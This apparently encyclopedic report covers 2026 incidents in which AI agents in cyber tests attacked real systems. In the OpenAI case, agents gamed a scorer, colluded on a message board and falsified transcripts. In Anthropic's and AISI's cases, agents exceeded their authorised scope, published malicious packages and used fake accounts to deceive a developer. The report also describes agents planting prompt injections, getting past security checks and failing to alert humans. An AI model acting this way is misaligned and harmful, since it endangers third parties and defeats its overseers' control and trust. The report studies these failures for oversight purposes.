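Task difficulty mattered too. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident, so a never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved. OpenAI's figures don't distinguish between two possible reasons for this. An agent may look for a way out because its task is hopeless, or it may find the board because hard tasks keep it working for longer. Nobody has shown that all 198 tasks are impossible.

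*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research concluded the agents mainly aimed to learn how to fool the scorer. The desire for a solution does not fully explain the attack, because most agents already had the correct flag when they broke into Hugging Face, having worked out from public code how to reproduce it. They expected that the flag might not pass, because ExploitGym's public scorer also checks the method. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

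OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. All three factors were already known, though the exact combination may have been rare. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, OpenAI had made the model persistent on purpose, and its staff had seen the message board twice.

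### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its products would have made such an incident much less likely. Its evidence comes from the test it built after the event. OpenAI reported that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the ChatGPT harness and prompt, and that it fell below 1% of the baseline in preliminary experiments with the harness and prompt of Codex, its coding tool. However, "can" suggests a favourable case, and OpenAI gave no baseline rate, number of runs or margin of error.

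The Codex prompt includes an instruction to stay within bounds, whereas the baseline used the lighter, generic prompts that OpenAI gives research models. Much of the effect could therefore come from that simple instruction. If so, OpenAI could have included it in the July tests without weakening the agents' attacks on their assigned targets. OpenAI's experiments changed the prompt and the harness together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

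Making each agent a hundred times less likely to attack an outside system also does not necessarily make an incident a hundred times less likely. Suppose that 1,000 agents work independently, somewhat fewer than the 1,200 that outside investigators counted on the message board, and that each has a 10% chance of attacking an outside system. At least one attack is then practically certain. If each agent's chance falls to 0.1%, the probability of at least one attack is still $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. These rates are hypothetical. In practice, better-behaved agents would also be less likely to build on an attack that another had started, but in July the 14 credentials that one agent found were enough to equip all the others.

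OpenAI also says that its chain-of-thought monitors, which search a model's reasoning for signs of misconduct, would in their current form have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The monitors were not running on these tests. OpenAI improved them after the incident with this kind of behaviour in mind, so some of that success reflects hindsight. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. On 27 June, staff received an alert, understood what the agents were doing and let the run continue.

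### How the published account grew

OpenAI released its account of the attack over five weeks, under growing pressure. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for details of the attack to be made available for study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, gave the fullest account before the technical report at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas (SC Media, 2026).

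| Date | Account | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI's first statement | OpenAI's models were responsible, and had escaped from an ExploitGym test through an unknown flaw |
| 27 July | Hugging Face's timeline | Dates of the attack, the 17,600 actions and the five customer datasets |
| 28 July | OpenAI's update | The name of the package server's software, the prototype status of the main model and the accounts on four other services |
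| 5 August | OpenAI's Black Hat talk | The message board, the first compromise of the package server and the attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and summary | The late May sighting, the 27 June alert and the analysis of training |

The later additions showed that the escape had a precedent. In its first statement, OpenAI said that models had escaped a "highly isolated" test environment through a single unknown flaw and that its security team had discovered the activity internally. It called these findings preliminary. The statement did not mention that agents had taken over the same package server less than a month earlier, or that OpenAI had opened a security incident about it on 5 July. A reader in late July would have thought the escape was a complete surprise. Two weeks later, the Black Hat talk described it as the second compromise of that server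 in two months, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' and Willison's accounts of the talk do not mention the 27 June alert. The advice to let the run continue appeared in the August report.

OpenAI's description of the models also changed. On 21 July it described the main one as a "pre-release model" even more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A week later it said that this model was an internal prototype never intended for release, and that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report is consistent with that statement, but in it OpenAI disclosed that a model related to Astra had been involved in the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

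Forlini noted that OpenAI had not published the instructions it gave the agents and had not responded when she asked about changes to the benchmark's standard prompts. The instructions are still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell how clearly OpenAI told the agents what was off limits.

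## METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face incident from inside OpenAI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI announced that its own models were behind the break-in, METR published a proposal for investigating such events. Companies would log cases in which agents acted against human intent, and outside researchers would lead, or at least closely review, a deeper investigation of the worst ones.

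According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards. It also wanted them to find out how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded with each other, and whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances. To find the cause, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether it had appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would work.

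METR said that investigators should have enough access to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts (the stored records of what each agent thought and did), interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. The most thorough investigations would also include ablations, experiments that remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes.

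METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that narrower initial investigations could get basic facts to the public sooner. Its proposal also covered how investigators should share their findings, according to the summary in METR's *Updates*. OpenAI announced that METR would assess its models' behaviour, and the two organisations agreed terms on 29 July.

### What OpenAI allowed

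Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated the incident with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. OpenAI limited them to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement left out METR's questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

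| METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to Internal Model 1, which made up about 95% of the agents in the attack |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of message board activity from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data, and ideally ablations | Neither, because the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
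| Weeks or months | Six days on site, over three visits |

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 transcripts that it had selected, then about 200 more, and handed over the full contents of the message board late on the last day. In their first draft, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions. After a second visit, they found that the selected transcripts held only a minority of the relevant activity, which OpenAI separately estimated at roughly 30%. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every ExploitGym agent that had interacted with the board, which returned 1,196 transcripts. To test this set, the team picked 100 messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that had produced them, and nearly all the others to an agent in the set.

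The extra visits changed the findings. On the third visit, the team discovered that some agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. The team also learned after the second visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent that had directed much of the work.

### What the agents did on the message board

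Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agent that started the board spent hours on its task before concluding that the flaw it was supposed to exploit could never reveal the flag. It then posted a request for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted. The next morning, a newer agent appeared with the same task and a much larger budget for its run. It took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Nine of the 30 agents that the team sampled at random had received work that traced back to it.

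The agents' rules for avoiding conflicts, such as inviting vetoes, didn't always work. One agent announced a high-stakes step, left about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead.

Wijk and colleagues write in their summary that within four hours of the first message, the agents had a "universal cheat", a way to work out the correct flag for any task. But the agents wrongly expected the scorer to also read their transcripts and check their method. Those that had already seen their flag through the cheat called themselves "poisoned". Over the following days, hundreds of agents worked on making a cheat look legitimate.

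Some of this research needed volunteers. To find out how grading worked, an agent had to finish its run and submit, so only other agents could use what it learned. The experiment might also spoil its score. In other experiments, an agent had to disable the program it was supposed to attack, and it would almost certainly fail its task if the experiment didn't work. The coordinating agent appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. One recruit tried to delay its experiment by two hours. Another agent told it that it was poisoned and had no score to lose, and that the result would help hundreds of others. The recruit appears to have gone through with the experiment.

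Wijk and colleagues describe such reasoning as "peer altruism". But many of the volunteers believed they had already failed or were about to run out of budget, so by their own estimate they gave up little. The agent that first suggested the grading experiments set one up for itself, then removed it minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its own score too high. OpenAI trained the agents in delegation, which could also explain why they took orders from each other, but the team could not investigate this.

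### What the agents knew

According to the investigators, OpenAI's unpublished instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents knew that attacking Hugging Face went beyond these limits. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of the test, but they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this.

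Ethical doubts rarely stopped agents from taking part. Of 533 agents active on the board during the main wave of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One agent held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. The agent that had found those credentials, and later the first way into Hugging Face's servers, vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset asking for access. It objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get into a system.

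None of the agents alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six that considered doing so. Some decided that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to report but did not look for one. It is therefore unclear whether an obvious reporting channel would have made a difference.

Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small-scale tests. Their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and the team found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to deceive people. More careful falsification would have been harder to find, so 7% is a minimum. In October METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure, because agents were starting to cover up evidence.

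### Answers to the test, or a way past the scorer

In July, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning how the scorer worked was the more important motive. They used AI tools to classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing for several reasons per agent.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
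|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Get the target program reset | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main motive per agent, the tools labelled the scorer as the motive for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. These figures are a weak basis for choosing between the two accounts, because most of the agents expressed both motives and the team had no time to check the labels closely. An agent that wanted records of earlier runs may also have been looking for either a solution to copy or clues about how those runs were graded.

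The order of events is better evidence. The agents could produce correct flags more than two days before the attack, so they did not need Hugging Face to get them. A worked solution would still have helped an agent whose task was possible to capture the flag in the approved way, but many agents were already confident that their task had no such solution.

The agents often had no definite plan. One that became a leading coordinator of the attack reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had budget to spare. The agent that had organised the earlier cheating research hoped that Hugging Face hosted the ExploitGym targets, which would let it swap in easier ones. It seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection.

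The two motives call for different fixes. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could remove much of the temptation by keeping solutions out of reach and dropping tasks that have no solution. Hiding the answers would do much less to stop agents that wanted to get a false result accepted. The agents' expectation of a strict check seems to have made things worse, because agents that could have submitted a flag and stopped went looking for inside knowledge of the grading instead. A scorer that actually checks the method would measure skill more accurately, but a model with the same tendencies might attack the scorer.

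The same habit could also affect oversight outside the test, because a monitor that blocks an agent's progress is an obstacle much like a strict scorer. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. In the examples the team saw, the agents did this only when a check blocked their next step.

OpenAI could help separate the two explanations by rerunning Internal Model 1 on an impossible task and telling it that only the flag counts. If the model then submitted the flag and stopped, its belief about the scorer would have driven much of the behaviour. The investigators had no access to the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers had none either.

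Impossible tasks are part of the problem on either account. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30–40% of ExploitGym's targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, whereas OpenAI's models had never solved 22% of the tasks. The two figures may measure slightly different things. Models may also have "solved" some impossible tasks earlier by other routes, which OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. If so, some of the capability scores were too high before the incident.

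### Using one of the suspects as an analyst

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators could not read them all, so they handed most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and produced well over a thousand pages. The investigators spot-checked the work but often had to defer to it, and they call such tools "often unreliable". The tools made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and the investigators expect others remain.

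GPT-5.6 Sol was also under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a harmless-looking description. When the team asked an analysis agent to review the episode, it suggested that the concern might be overstated, partly because other agents on the board had approved the change.

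The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) presented this dependence on AI as a paradox that could weaken such investigations. One investigator was somewhat more reassuring, writing on X that the team had no strong reason to expect sabotage and had a pretty good overall understanding of the agents' reasoning on some important topics. In the same post, archived by the newsletter The Code, the investigator warned that this kind of work looked likely to get harder.

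Some findings depend on these tools much more than others do. Anyone with the data could count the messages again or check that agents shared credentials. But the ranking of motives and the finding that attempts to deceive humans were rare rest largely on the judgement of GPT-5.6 Sol, which may have been too charitable on both points.

### The dispute over independence

Critics welcomed the findings but objected that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. The agreed dates excluded the May message board and the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster on 19 July. The investigators did see some evidence from outside those dates. At their request, OpenAI shared a transcript from 26 June in which an agent was already discovering a message board. The records from the July board ran to 19 July and showed a later group of agents finding it again, but the team did not investigate this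 later activity because it fell outside the agreed dates.

The investigators could describe one week in detail but could not explain how the agents came to behave as they did. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job, so no one outside OpenAI has yet confirmed its account of how training encouraged the behaviour.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The investigators' private draft contained over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some context about how Internal Model 1 was trained and used, and its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. The investigators say that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

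Some critics argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent, because OpenAI controlled the editing, supplied the credits and would decide whether to invite METR back. The credits seem the least worrying of these, since METR took no payment and used the credits to analyse OpenAI's own data. The need for future invitations is a more serious problem, which METR acknowledges. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew they might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but the team stood by its conclusions.

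METR and Redwood defended the arrangement by noting that OpenAI had invited them back twice, answering their questions and supplying more data each time. They called this a strong precedent for future investigations. They also published many embarrassing findings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), published on Don't Worry About the Vase, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found OpenAI's own report disappointing and short on self-reflection, and the outside report startling. But most of the startling material concerns the agents. The seven questions did not cover decisions by OpenAI's staff, such as letting a run continue after the alert of 27 June.

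METR kept its access after the report. In October it announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses. This somewhat supports METR's view that cooperation leads to more openness, but it also fits the critics' suspicion that OpenAI was comfortable with the terms.

Others wanted a different arrangement. ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), dated 30 July, had called for a thorough investigation, supported by independent auditors, to inform further action by the US government. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published in September, that outside evaluators should work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Outsiders have usually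 tested models shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development. Embedded evaluators might have seen the message board in May, when OpenAI's own staff first noticed it.

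## Anthropic searches its own records and finds three intrusions, July 2026

Two days after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking whether Claude had ever done anything similar. It conducted a transcript review, searching the stored records of 141,006 cyber test runs for behaviour that people had missed at the time. These were the runs in which it thought Claude could have gone online. Anthropic said in September that it had relied on an AI agent for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly.

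In six of the runs, Claude had reached the internet and broken into real systems. Four of the six affected the same company, so Anthropic reported three incidents, one for each victim. The earliest dated from April. The search missed a group of runs that also had internet access, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident among them.

Anthropic began the review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber tests the same day, after finding records in which Claude might have been online. It identified the three incidents on Friday. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular, which had built all the test environments involved, and began contacting the victims. By 30 July, when it published its findings, it had reached two of them, neither of which had detected the intrusion.

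All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks whose prompts wrongly told Claude that it had no internet access. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. According to Anthropic, neither company knew the connection was live until the review.

### A real company with a fictional target's name

Claude Opus 4.7's task was to break into an invented company's chat application and find the name of one of its users. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, the model spent about 1,800 of its roughly 2,070 actions attacking the intended target without success. It then looked for anything else belonging to the company and found a real business with almost the same name, whose application was on the public internet.

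Across the four runs, the model took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found. Anthropic added in its September account that the model had downloaded users' email addresses and chat histories and deleted a user's account.

In all four runs the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied closely, the attack ended only when the company's server stopped responding.

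### A malicious package that ran on 15 machines

Claude Mythos 5 was also attacking an invented company. It found instructions in the company's files for new developers to install a particular package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package did not exist, and the model decided to publish one under that name, containing hidden code, and wait for its target to install it.

This took most of the session. The model needed a PyPI account, which required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email service that worked. Anthropic thought a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just a test.

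The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time, 15 real machines installed and ran it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. That limited the damage, but one vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into the vendor's live database. The model had no information about this vendor when it published the package. It was preparing another malicious package when the session timed out.

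Early in the run, the model had reasoned that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, and partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. Both the organisations and the date were real. When the scanners installed its package, the model took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

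### A model that stopped

The third case involved an unreleased internal research model at Anthropic. The target machine shut down partway through the model's task because the test environment kept it running for only 24 hours. The model looked for the target elsewhere and ended up on the public internet. It spent a long time testing whether this internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica.

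The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's internet-facing application using well-known techniques. It assumed the machines it found belonged to other contestants' exercises. It downloaded files and installed a script that gave it remote control. It later noticed that the machine was in a cloud account unconnected to the challenge, concluded that the company was real, and stopped the attack without prompting.

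This task had become impossible, and Opus 4.7 turned to the real company only after failing for a long time against the correct target. OpenAI's agents also looked for other ways to finish a task when they could not do it as intended.

### Anthropic's July diagnosis

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it noted that the two are not perfectly distinct. It argued that a capture-the-flag task is by design an instruction to attack another system, and that Claude had been told in its prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access. Test designers often add realistic details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence of a real one. Claude therefore, "arguably reasonably", took real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own. It thought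 Claude would probably not have gone online if the prompt had clearly specified which systems were in scope.

This explanation best fits the internal research model, which attacked while it believed its target was simulated and stopped when it concluded the target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 poorly, because that model knew it was attacking a real company. Anthropic responded that Opus 4.7 had assumed the company was part of the challenge. But a false statement about internet access does not explain why the model assumed that a real business had agreed to let it break in.

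Mythos 5 is a harder case because it reached the right conclusion and then convinced itself otherwise. Even in July, Anthropic wrote that the lengths this model went to in publishing its package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever it believed about its environment. By 31 August, Anthropic listed two alignment issues alongside the operational failure, and in September it withdrew the July diagnosis.

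Anthropic also found it somewhat encouraging that only the newest of the three models had stopped. It called this consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison because the models had different tasks and saw different evidence that their targets were real. Even the newest model had gone further than Anthropic would have liked before it stopped.

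### How Anthropic distinguished its case from OpenAI's

Anthropic described its incidents as "quite different" from the Hugging Face break-in, except that in both cases models had reached systems they should not have. It found its incidents through its own search, before the victims noticed them. Its models went online through an open path, while OpenAI's exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Anthropic's newest model also stopped after identifying its target as real.

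The most important of these differences is that Claude's path was open, so the incidents do not show whether it would have broken through a barrier. The difference in detection reflects less well on Anthropic than it first appears. Anthropic searched only because of OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the earliest of the three incidents, and without the search two of the victims might never have learned of the intrusions.

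Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) pointed out that in both companies' incidents, the models seemed focused on completing their assigned tests rather than pursuing independent goals.

### OpenAI's two further cases and Meta's

On 29 July, two days after Anthropic had alerted it, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had been involved in an incident too. OpenAI made this public on 4 August. Its account closely matches the Opus 4.7 case, including a fictional target with the same name as a real website. The model broke into the site through what appeared to be a basic weakness, then found credentials and used them to operate it. Irregular had identified no impact beyond the site's data, though its audit was still under way.

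OpenAI did not name the model. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* lists GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved in Irregular's tests, but OpenAI's statement mentions GPT-5.6 Sol only in connection with its other case, from AISI's test.

AISI attributed two of the 19 unsanctioned actions it found in that test to GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest to another laboratory's models. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public view, and registered accounts with outside network services. In the other, it made a server in its test environment reachable from the public internet. The server held attack code, but the set-up did not work, and AISI found no evidence that any real system had contacted the server. AISI counted both actions as unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the simulated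 network and the task did not require them.

Meta's case became public through the press the next day. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cited people familiar with the matter in reporting for The Information that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed an intrusion. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said in a statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of its models internet access, and that the model had exploited a vulnerability in a third-party service. The statement as reported there did not mention changes to the victim's systems.

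Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before. First-hand statements from OpenAI, Meta and Irregular therefore all point to the same vendor, with AISI's test as the exception.

### What Irregular said

Irregular published its own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in mid-August. It focused on a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company steal data from a production database. Staff had invented the company's name. Irregular normally checks that such names don't belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known real domain, a mistake it attributed to "human oversight".

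The instructions gave the models the target's name and its addresses inside Irregular's network. The models stayed inside that network in the vast majority of runs. Irregular said the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually late in a run, after hundreds of turns.

Irregular also traced the whole issue to "a single evaluation scenario". This seems inconsistent with Anthropic's report, where each of the three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The name clash explains the Opus 4.7 case and OpenAI's, but it had nothing to do with Mythos 5's package or the research model's scan. All of these cases involved unintended internet access.

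Irregular saw nothing particularly notable in the incident about any specific model's capabilities or behaviour. The real website lacked several common protections, and most of the leading models could have broken into it easily. This is a good argument about capability but a weaker one about behaviour, because an easy target does not explain why a model attacked an outside site when its instructions gave it addresses inside the network.

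Irregular said the intrusions went unnoticed because its tests are hard to monitor. It runs thousands of simulations before a model's release, typically within 48 to 72 hours, and the logs are full of attacks because the models are being tested on their ability to attack. Existing monitoring tools flag most of this legitimate activity as dangerous. But any outside connection is a warning sign in a test meant to be offline, and software can detect one without distinguishing permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called blocking such access a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

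Responsibility for the connection is less clear. Meta attributed the misconfiguration to Irregular. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and its partner, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A source told Axios that the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically ran with internet access (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*). If so, the connection may have been a normal part of Irregular's set-up, which its customers' prompts wrongly described as having no internet access.

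Irregular maintains that realistic tests sometimes require controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet. For now, however, it has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor.

### Google's late confirmation

Irregular wrote in August that it had timed its account to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it wrote that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. The second statement was accurate, because Google did not confirm until 18 September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, also during a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular. The fictional target again shared its name with a real company. Sabin reports that Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials it had found in a public repository in the other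 two.

Google had known about the intrusions since the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The Wall Street Journal, in a passage quoted by Willison, reported that Google had not considered public disclosure necessary because Gemini had done the companies no harm and had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target was real. Google contacted the affected companies. But under its reasoning, a developer decides whether its own model did any harm, and the public would not have known about the intrusions if the Journal had not reported them.

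Irregular then confirmed that the breaches at all four laboratories were part of the same issue. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, concluded that the apparent string of breakouts was substantially one problem at one supplier, and had more to do with supplier management than with model capability. Because the cases share a cause, they should not count as four independent failures of containment. But that cause explains only how the models got online. Models from four developers, trained separately, went on to attack real systems, so the behaviour is not unique to Claude.

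The number of victims is also uncertain. Irregular wrote that different customers' models had attacked the same real domain, so adding up the victims each laboratory disclosed would count at least one company more than once. Opus 4.7 found user accounts in the real company's system whose names suggested a hacking exercise, so Anthropic suspects that other AI agents had already been there.

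## The UK AI Security Institute reports on its own test, August 2026

AISI designed the test it wrote about on 4 August itself, without Irregular, and deliberately gave its agents internet access, so it had no supplier to blame. As a government evaluator, it also had no model to sell. That makes it a poor fit for the suspicion, held by commentators whom the legal news service Out-Law mentioned, that such incidents were a stunt to show off developers' new tools.

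### The test and the count

AISI wanted to compare a new cyber range with one it already used. Seven models made 122 attempts at the two ranges. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems, and ran without the developers' cyber classifiers.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
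| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

UK AISI warned against reading the 19 actions as 19 separate incidents, because most were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The other five models took no such actions, but this is weak evidence that they would not, since they averaged fewer than nine runs each.

### Invented supporters for a malicious change

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that the target is expected to install. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the agent first tried to solve the challenge by permitted means and failed. It then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, where programmers share code, and looked for a project it could corrupt. It chose one that belonged to a real developer with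 no connection to the test.

The agent bypassed GitHub's sign-up checks, opened an account, submitted a change containing malicious code and emailed the developer to urge approval. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent used a fake account to post reassurances. After a reviewer found problems, it called them an "honest mistake", pretended to fix them and tried to secretly put the malicious code back. According to AISI, it also edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity.

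The maintainer never approved the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases the agents failed only because people were vigilant.

AISI said it had never before seen autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. More than half of the incidents in METR's catalogue had already combined deception with overreach, but those agents had mostly deceived their own users and operators, whereas this one invented people to manipulate a stranger.

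### Other targets and a public message board

The agent also sent messages and files to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. Some of these contained prompt injections, hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI system that reads them. XenoSpectrum, summarising Anthropic's review of the eight other Mythos 5 runs, lists a fake payment page meant to spread malware and an attempt to log in to a real developer's GitHub account. In five of the eight, the model tried to plant instructions for an AI that it expected to review its code.

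The agents that reused an earlier agent's accounts and files did so at its invitation. It had left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing what it had left there. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* adds that the agents used a shared repository as a message board, where one wrote rules reminding the others to be careful with shared usage limits and asking them to post any solutions they found.

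This resembles the board on OpenAI's package server, except that AISI's agents put theirs on a public website. OpenAI had traced its agents' habit to training in delegation, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's model wrote the notes at AISI.

### Why AISI said its agents had not escaped

AISI did not count the use of the internet connection as an escape, because the connection was part of the test's design. It found no attempt to break out of the virtual machines or attack AISI's own systems. XenoSpectrum reports that in six of the other Mythos 5 runs the model repeatedly guessed at the password of the "evaluation computer", which may conflict with that finding. There is no conflict if that machine was part of the simulated network, but the phrase could also mean the computer the agent was working from.

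AISI's description is accurate on the main point but offers little reassurance, because the sandbox protected AISI's network from the agents but did not protect people on GitHub.

AISI also stressed that the tested configurations were not commercially available. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic supplies Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work, without the safety classifiers built into Fable 5, its generally available counterpart. Those organisations may therefore be using something close to what AISI tested, though presumably for different tasks.

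### Three days, then one hour

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get past restrictions on GitHub. Staff began checking its activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. They declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines.

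A one-hour response is good, but nobody noticed the unsanctioned activity for three days after it began on 25 July. The alert also depended on which tool the agent used, and an agent that reached GitHub through an ordinary connection might have continued for longer. XenoSpectrum reports that the most serious run ended when the agent reached its token limit, which suggests the response may have come too late to interrupt it.

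AISI then used automated scans and expert reading to search all 122 runs, which NSFOCUS says contained more than 212,000 messages. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what had happened, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

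### The four causes, and a fifth

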